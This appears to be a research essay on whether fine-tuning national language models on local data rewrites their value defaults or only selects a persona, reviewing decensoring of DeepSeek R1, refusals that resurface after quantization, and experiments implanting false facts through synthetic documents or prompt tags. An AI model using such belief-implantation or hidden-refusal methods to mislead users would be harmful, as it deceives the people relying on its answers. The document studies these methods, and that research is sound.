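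The study's list of models does not include an untuned Qwen3.5-27B, the base of all 22 country-tuned versions, so readers cannot calculate what share of the gap the tuning closed. The SEA-LION model is the same size and, judging by its name, has a closely related base. With the untuned model as a reference, the study could have compared, at least for Singapore, the effect of tuning on a thousand examples with the effect of a regional developer's full training on what may be the same base.

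### Questionnaires and concrete situations

The participants also answered concrete questions, such as whether a person should avoid the spotlight. For each question, they chose the values that mattered and ranked them. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign each chosen value to one of Schwartz's ten, then checked whether each participant's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they ranked higher. The answers did so in about 53 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

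Participants' priorities varied so much by topic that one set per country can't describe them. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but gave self-direction far more weight in questions about their own life choices (0.361 against 0.115).

The 53 percent figure probably understates the link. People picked about three values per question from a short list, and the calculation distinguishes only the first choice from the rest. Errors in assigning values to the ten categories also push the result towards 50 percent. But the true figure would have to be much higher before a questionnaire could stand in for the advice a model gives.

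Measurements on models are consistent with this. Role-play brought some general models' answers closer to the participants' on a second questionnaire, based on Geert Hofstede's work, but did not consistently do so on the concrete questions.

Users' votes between rival answers, which Vreš and colleagues used for their Slovene model, can't replace a direct test of values, because a local model can win votes by writing better Slovene. Yao and colleagues examined an existing collection of conversations about values and controversies in which people had explained why they preferred one answer to another. Only 11.4 percent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness.

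### A Chinese model retrained on censored topics

In 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to change its political default. R1 tended to evade questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or to answer with the official line. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company's description of its method. Experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognize them. It used the classifier to find 40,000 suitable prompts in several languages among those that users had allowed it to train on. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, Perplexity also collected factual answers. It called the retrained model R1-1776.

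At 300 tokens per example, the 40,000 examples come to 12 million tokens, eight times the typical small dose. The real figure could be several times higher because reasoning models write out long chains of thought, but it would still be tiny compared with the pretraining data of a model with 671 billion parameters.

Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and language models judged how often the model evaded a question or gave a sanitized answer. The company presents the model as unbiased and free of censorship. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 refused ten groups of topics when its weights were rounded to 8 bits, but none of them at full precision.

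Rounding is a routine way to make a model cheaper to run and adds no information about Chinese politics, so the old refusals must have survived the retraining in some form. Rager and colleagues add that Perplexity's developers had evaluated the full-precision version, but its service ran on the rounded one until the company corrected the problem in April 2025. A test of a national model should use the exact version that the public gets.

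The refusals may also have been easier to change than most values. *R1dacted* (2025) describes a set of 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, which contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13 percent of them. This suggests that much of R1's behaviour came from its later training, and a default learned late should be easier to replace than one learned from trillions of tokens of text. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the prompts were chosen for R1's refusals.

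Refusals are also a special case because they have an obvious replacement. When R1-1776 stops refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square, it can give a factual answer of the kind included in its training data. A stance on marriage has no replacement that obvious. Perplexity's result therefore shows that tens of thousands of targeted examples can change most of a narrow political default, at least at full precision, but it is weak evidence about defaults on family, religion or authority.

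### Values that arrive with model-written answers

The 70-billion-parameter models that Rager and colleagues tested are versions of Llama 3.3, an American model that DeepSeek fine-tuned to reason like its own much larger R1. The original Llama answered questions about Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, but DeepSeek's version refused them. Yet Rager and colleagues describe R1's fine-tuning tasks as mostly logic, reasoning and coding.

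An American base thus acquired a Chinese political default through training on a Chinese model's behaviour. Rager and colleagues can't tell from refusals alone whether a developer intended them. Either way, a base model's country of origin doesn't determine whose defaults the finished model has, because the model that generated its later training data may matter more.

Some national projects use a foreign assistant to write their instruction data, as AI Singapore did with Gemma and Qwen for version 3 of SEA-LION. The developers also mention examples handwritten by Southeast Asians, but they say that every pair in the second round not written by Gemma or Qwen was in English. If this is literally true, local writers contributed no regional-language examples to that round. The first round was mostly in English, so foreign models may have supplied nearly all the examples of how an assistant behaves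 in Thai or Vietnamese.

Translation has much the same effect. Suppose that in an English training example, a woman asks how to tell her parents she is moving in with her boyfriend, and the answer advises her to be honest and set boundaries. Translated into Thai, the answer still treats the decision as hers alone. A Thai writer might have first asked whether her parents know the boyfriend, or suggested an engagement. A bilingual reviewer checking the translation for errors would find none.

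Models usually pick up the stances in their instruction data, as experiments by Bhatia and colleagues showed. Because instruction tuning comes after training on local text, it can hide what the model learned from that text, and it can also create a change that looks local. If the Llama version of SEA-LION answers a question about religion differently from Meta's assistant, the difference could come from Southeast Asian newspapers. It could equally come from Alibaba's Qwen through the instruction data, since Qwen's answers might be closer to Indonesian opinion on that question. Finding that a model's answers have moved closer to the population's is therefore not enough to show that local text caused the change.

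Foreign instruction data doesn't necessarily override local value defaults, because most of it concerns mathematics, code and everyday tasks. A developer can also prompt the model that generates the data to answer from a local point of view, but the answers will still reflect the foreign model's version of that view, which may be stereotyped.

### What comparisons of released models cannot isolate

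A released model differs from its base in several ways at once. The table lists the pairs of causes that the studies above do not separate, with an example of each pair and a comparison that would separate them.

| Causes left mixed together | Example | Comparison that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Local text and later instruction data | SEA-LION v3 | The same value questions after every stage |
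| Local content and further training of any kind | Nordic-Llama3 | The same base trained on equally much neutral text in the same language |
| Local values and those of the model that wrote the answers | Gemma's and Qwen's pairs in SEA-LION v3 | The same requests answered by local writers |
| A new default and better role-play | AceGPT | The same questions without a persona |
| The local data and two companies' different ways of tuning | Typhoon and Meta's Llama 3 assistant | One tuning recipe applied to both base models |
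| The amount of data and its kind | The 22 versions of Qwen3.5-27B | Several sizes of each dataset |

Outsiders can make only some of these comparisons. Anyone can ask AceGPT the survey questions again without a persona, but separating the effect of the text from that of the instruction data requires the intermediate models. The neutral-text control requires repeating the most expensive part of the training without producing a model to release, so a national project has little reason to pay for it.

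The amount of local data needed to shift a model's value defaults is the hardest thing to establish. Each released model provides only one data point, and the models differ in base, language, year and method, so nobody can combine them to look for a threshold. The amount of local data used is often uncertain too. Chae and colleagues note that the developers of most of the sovereign models they tested have not disclosed their training data, which rules out a reliable estimate of how much local text it contained.

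## Tests that separate a selected persona from rewritten values

Outsiders can't rerun a released model's training to see which step changed its default, but anyone with the weights can test how deep the change goes. The table turns the conditions for value rewriting into tests and adds a test of the model's internals. Its example is a model that, after training on Slovene data, advises a grown woman to seek her parents' blessing before she marries.

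| Test | Result that counts against rewriting | What the opposite result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in English and in a third language | The new advice appears only in Slovene | The change is not tied to one language |
| Set tasks on topics absent from the data, such as planning care for an ageing parent | The model handles them as it did before | The change is broader than the training data |
| Tell the model to ignore its recent training, or argue with it | It goes back to its old advice | The new stance withstands pressure |
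| Train it further on unrelated material | The old advice returns | The new default doesn't need constant reinforcement |
| Train it on opposite examples | Undoing the change takes far less data than installing it | The old default has lost its advantage |
| Compare the model's internal activity before and after | The shift follows directions the base model already had | Training added something the base model lacked |

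Failing a test is more informative than passing it. A model that has merely selected a Slovene character could play that character in every language and on every topic, so it would pass the first two tests easily. This is probably why the change spread from gender to the economy in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Selection also doesn't predict any drift under unrelated training, so such a model could pass that test too. Only the test of how hard it is to undo the change compares the old default with the new one directly, and that test also has problems.

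### Depth tests for implanted facts

The most developed tests of this kind concern facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false claims, for example that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, a language model generated 40,000 documents written as if the claim were true. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama on the mixture with LoRA. This method, synthetic document finetuning, is in effect a small amount of continued pretraining on purpose-made text. For comparison, they also tried a persuasive system prompt and direct edits to the weights.

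They tested whether the model used the claim when nobody mentioned it, such as when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To put the model under pressure, they told it in one prompt that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another test, they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

Both models applied the claims widely, but the prompted model often dropped them under pressure, while the document-trained model mostly kept them unless a claim blatantly contradicted basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. So a model can pass one test of depth and fail another on the same claim.

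A prompt is about the purest case of selection, since it changes no weights. Pressure is therefore an easy way to expose a borrowed stance, while wide use of the stance is weak evidence that the model's values were rewritten. But Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, and they name normative beliefs as a gap. Common sense can refute a wrong oven temperature but not a view about marriage, so a test of values would have to argue for the opposite stance. It would also have to put the untouched base model under the same pressure, arguing against its liberal advice. If the base model gives up that advice as quickly as the Slovene model gives up its own stance, the test shows only that both tend to agree with whoever is talking to them.

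In the third part of the study, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes classed most implanted claims as true, but they did the same for the prompted model. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained new probes to tell them apart. These caught most of the false facts and missed only the most plausible, such as claims about events after the model's original training had ended. Even when a probe succeeds, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves the false facts, because the probe may have picked up some quirk of the synthetic documents.

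Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, give a stronger reason not to rely on internal evidence alone. They trained Qwen3-8B to treat any fact inside a special tag in the prompt as its own knowledge. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new false facts without citing the prompt in 86 percent of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9 percent for the original model. Using a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it points towards, they found words such as "false" and "wrong" about as rarely for these false facts as for true ones. Yet the belief depends on a tag that a user can remove. A stance that a prompt switches on can therefore look genuine in the model's internal activity, although the model abandoned these beliefs under pressure more readily than beliefs implanted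 with documents.

The researchers then rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. The model's scores improved, but the researchers warn that training against a measure of depth makes the measure harder to trust. A national project would have the same problem if it chose between versions of its model by their scores on these tests.

### Other languages and unrelated training

Two experiments apply the tests of language and later training to an actual value, though not a national one. In the earlier one, *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on either about 2,500 documents favourable to animals or about as many question-and-answer pairs with a similar message. Their test has 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife, and a model judges whether the answers take animals' interests into account. They then trained both versions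 on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals.

| Stage | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before unrelated tuning | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 unrelated examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 unrelated examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document-trained model lost 29 points after fine-tuning on roughly as many unrelated examples as it had seen documents, and those examples were probably much shorter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh list survival of later fine-tuning among their contributions, but they write in the abstract that the advantage over question-and-answer pairs disappears after 5,000 examples, which fits the table better. The comparison also doesn't show which format works better per token, because the documents supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens and the pairs 0.19 million.

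It is less clear whether the value itself disappeared. The other model gained 11 points from data unrelated to animals, so the score must depend partly on how the model answers questions in general. Measuring how much compassion was left would require giving an untouched Llama the same 5,000 examples and comparing the scores.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also point out that Tice and colleagues found the effects of similar documents to be robust to later instruction tuning. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues began with base models, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh began with a finished assistant. If so, changes to other models that started from an assistant, such as the Llama version of SEA-LION v3, should also be more fragile.

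*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) started from a Llama 3.1 8B already trained on 3,000 compassion documents and tuned it on 5,000 English examples, which were either general requests for help or programming tasks. The animal test had grown to 114 questions and now included 84 in other languages, such as Arabic, Hebrew, Thai and Vietnamese.

| Model | English questions | Questions in other languages |
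|---|---|---|
| Compassion-trained model | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| After general requests for help | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| After programming tasks | 65.2% | 48.6% |

Tuning on general English requests left the model with 59 percent of its earlier score, both in English and in the other languages. Seawell and colleagues conclude that the compassion documents had taught the model a value it holds deeply and across languages.

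That may be so, but they report no score for a Llama that never saw the documents, so nobody can tell how much of the 38.6 percent was due to the documents. The general requests also seem to have made the model worse overall. Its score fell from 56 to 22 percent on control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that plainly can't feel.

"Unrelated training" evidently covers very different things, since the same model would have passed after training on programming data and failed after training on general requests. A test of a national model should use the kind of data that local companies will add, and ideally more than one kind.

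### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested reversal itself in the experiments that accompany their elasticity theorem, looking for two effects. The first is resistance, where training moves a model away from its pretrained behaviour less easily than back towards it. The second is rebound, where a model returns to its pretrained behaviour faster the further tuning has moved it away.

To measure resistance, they split an instruction set into three parts, trained the model on each in turn, and saved a copy after each part. Each copy then wrote answers to new prompts. In forward training, an earlier copy learned from a later copy's answers, and in inverse training, a later copy learned from an earlier copy's. They compared the training loss, which is lower when a model better predicts the answers it is learning from. These are the results for Llama 2 7B on Alpaca.

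| Copies compared | Forward loss | Inverse loss |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.2018 | 0.1589 |
| Second and third | 0.2143 | 0.1953 |
| First and third | 0.2346 | 0.1666 |

The inverse loss was lower in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets, though sometimes only barely (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). But forward and inverse training used different answers. If the earlier copies wrote text that was more uniform and therefore easier to predict, the inverse loss would be lower without any pull towards the base model. Subtracting each copy's loss on its own answers could be a simple correction. Even the first copy had already gone through a third of the tuning, so returning to it is not the same as returning to the base model.

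The rebound experiments are closer to a national project's concerns. The researchers tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models trained on more positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster during the negative training. The decline was steep at first, then slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep part to rebound and the slow part to resistance near the pretrained distribution.

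The rebound grew with model size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining across TinyLlama checkpoints saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If the trend continues, a base model pretrained on 36 trillion tokens should rebound more strongly than any of these models.

A pull towards the base model can't explain everything Ji and colleagues report, because models with more positive training fell faster and also ended up lower. Suppose the base model writes positive reviews half the time, and two tuned models do so 90 and 70 percent of the time. If the negative examples remove half of each model's distance from the base, the models end at 70 and 60 percent. The first falls twice as far but still writes more positive reviews than the second. Some other effect must explain why the models with more positive training ended up lower. Perhaps training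 on 10,000 film reviews made a model faster at learning from any film reviews, including negative ones.

The researchers also reversed the order on the film reviews, training on negative examples first and then positive ones, and found rebound again. This fits elasticity, because a base model that has read both kinds of review should return to the middle from either side, but it would also happen if recent tuning were easy to overwrite. The reversed experiment would be more informative for safety, where base models presumably start nearer to one side, but the paper reports it only for reviews.

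Neither task involves national values. The tone of a film review is close to style, and a refusal is a rather narrow habit. A view on parental blessing, however, is connected to views on marriage, age and authority. Those connections could make that view harder to reverse, or could give the opposite examples more ways to change it.

### Looking for the old character inside the model

Selection leaves the repertoire of characters as it was, so researchers can look for the old characters inside a tuned model. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed four traits (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) through the training of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published copies from every stage. A persona vector is the model's average activity when its text shows a trait minus its average activity when its text shows the opposite. To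 steer a model with it, the researchers add a scaled copy at one layer:

h′ = h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

where h is the model's activity, v the persona vector, ‖v‖ its length, μ the typical length of the activity at that layer and c the strength of the push. With c at 0.2, the push is a fifth as long as the activity it changes.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, although humour barely emerged even by the end. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions, compared with near zero for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. Instruction tuning weakened only rudeness, and the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell mainly during preference optimization. The researchers conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training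 "only tunes its volume".

The results were similar for a second model, Apertus 8B, except that vectors for evil taken before the model had been trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its finished assistant. Later training can therefore make an early vector ineffective, at least for one trait. A vector that still works shows that the model can express a trait, but not that it does so by default.

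The experiment says nothing yet about local text, but its method would carry over. Researchers could extract a vector v from the foreign base model for, say, Slovene as opposed to American views of family. After the local training, they would record how far the average activity on plain value questions had moved, and call that shift Δ. The share of the shift that follows the old direction is

share = (Δ · v)² / (‖Δ‖² × ‖v‖²)

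which is the square of the cosine between the two. A cosine of 0.8 gives 64 percent. A high share would point to selection of a character that the base model already had. A low share would be ambiguous, since better Slovene grammar also changes the activity, and a control model trained on neutral Slovene text would have to show how much of the shift is due to that.

The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, less than a third of the amount of authentic Slovene text that exists. A national corpus may therefore be large enough to teach a model a new character. But those 12 billion tokens came at the start of training, when the model had nothing to unlearn, and evil characters are far more common in web text than any particular kind of Slovene.

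Anthropic researchers mapped characters on a larger scale by recording the activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while each played 275 characters. The direction that accounted for most of the variation ran from characters such as consultants and analysts to ones such as ghosts and hermits. They call it the Assistant Axis and define it as the average difference between the Assistant's activity and that of the other characters. The base versions they checked had a very similar axis, which already linked the Assistant's end to therapists, consultants and coaches. Pushing a tuned model away from that end made it more likely to take on other identities.

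The axis could help distinguish two kinds of local default. A national model may still have the usual Assistant persona with a new opinion about parental blessing, or it may have moved along the axis towards a village elder persona. The second kind would probably be less stable and might lose some of the Assistant's other habits. Since Qwen3-32B is also the base of Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, researchers could make this comparison directly for a released national model.

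Anthropic also found that models stay near the Assistant persona in conversations about coding but drift away from it in emotional or philosophical ones. Someone whose parents oppose her marriage is likely to write emotionally, so a model may answer her tenth message differently from a single survey question. A test of whether a default holds should therefore include long conversations.

Internal evidence and behaviour can also support opposite conclusions. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built a steering direction permanently into models' weights and then fine-tuned the models. In some of them the old behaviour largely returned, even though fine-tuning had reversed on average only 0.4 percent of the edit, and never more than 2 percent. Fine-tuning had altered the weights along the same direction, but in a pattern almost unrelated to the original one, so the old behaviour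 came back through a different mechanism. A national model could likewise return to its foreign stances while keeping nearly all the weight changes made by the local text.

### The native-model control

The most serious objection to the reversal test is that language models may be easy to retune whatever their history. A hundred partisan answers were enough to shift Llama 2's stances on several topics, and it had acquired those stances from its original developer. If 500 foreign examples undo a Slovene default, they might undo any other default just as easily.

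The test compares the national model with a native model, one trained from scratch largely on local text, whose local default therefore comes from its own pretraining. Researchers would give both models the same foreign examples and count how many it takes to move each one halfway to the foreign default. The numbers in the table are invented.

| National model on a foreign base | Native model | What it would show |
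|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | Any default is easy to undo, so the test reveals nothing about the foreign base |
| 500 | 5,000 | The national model's default is shallower than one learned in pretraining |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | The added text produced a default as durable as a native one |

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) gives some reason to expect the result in the second row. It cites two safety studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues, which found that behaviours acquired in pretraining are harder to remove later. It is unclear whether this applies to stances on family or religion.

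A fair comparison would be difficult to arrange. Ji and colleagues found that rebound grows with model size and pretraining volume, so a small native model trained on one trillion tokens might hold its default better than a national model only because it is small. The two models would also need the same instruction tuning, since otherwise the native one may have picked up foreign stances from translated conversations before the test begins. A native Slovene model would still have to be trained mostly on foreign text, because there isn't enough Slovene text.

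A more practical test would be to train two small models from scratch on the same text. One would get the local part throughout pretraining, and the other would get it only at the end. Minder and colleagues used this design for their comments on a constitution. The comparison would show whether the timing of local text affects how durable a default is when model size and total text volume are equal, but not whether the result holds for a model a hundred times larger.

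### Degrees instead of a line

Every test in the battery gives a number, such as the share of languages in which the new default holds or the number of turns of argument it survives. None of these numbers has an obvious threshold that separates a selected persona from rewritten values.

One possible test is to reverse the change and divide the data needed to undo it by the data needed to install it. A ratio of 1 means the old default has lost its advantage. This works if both steps use similar examples. But if a project installs a default with 100 billion tokens of plain text and undoes it with 5,000 chat examples, the ratio is 0.000015, which mostly reflects the difference between newspapers and targeted answers. A default installed with that much plain text would always look shallow by this measure.

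A fairer version of the test would bring the model to a point halfway between the two defaults and make two copies. One copy would then train on local examples and the other on the same number of foreign ones, matched for length and clarity of stance. If the foreign examples move their copy further, the old default is still easier to restore. The result will depend on the learning rate and on how well the examples are matched, and a small difference between the copies could reverse when the test is repeated.

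The tests may also give conflicting results. The model that used the inverse cube law in physics problems but rejected it in a text had learned the law by one test but not by the other. Similarly, a national model could keep its stance in every language and through an hour of argument, yet revert after 300 examples. Whether its values count as rewritten or merely selected would then depend on the test, and a ministry that wants a stable public service might reasonably choose a different test from a researcher who studies how models work.

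Peng and colleagues, whose work Bach and colleagues build on, changed a safety-trained model's weights by small random amounts and found that its safety held within a certain range and collapsed abruptly beyond it. Researchers could probe a value default in the same way, and the return of refusals in a version of R1-1776 after rounding suggests this would be worthwhile. But an abrupt collapse as the weights change doesn't imply a sharp threshold in the amount of data, because each additional billion tokens might move the model only a little further from the point of collapse.

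Evidence for a threshold amount of training text would be convincing if models trained on increasing amounts of the same text began to pass several of the tests at about the same amount. If their results improved smoothly, or if they began to pass each test at a different amount, "rewritten" would describe one end of a scale, and researchers would have to decide before the experiment how far along it a model must be to count as rewritten.
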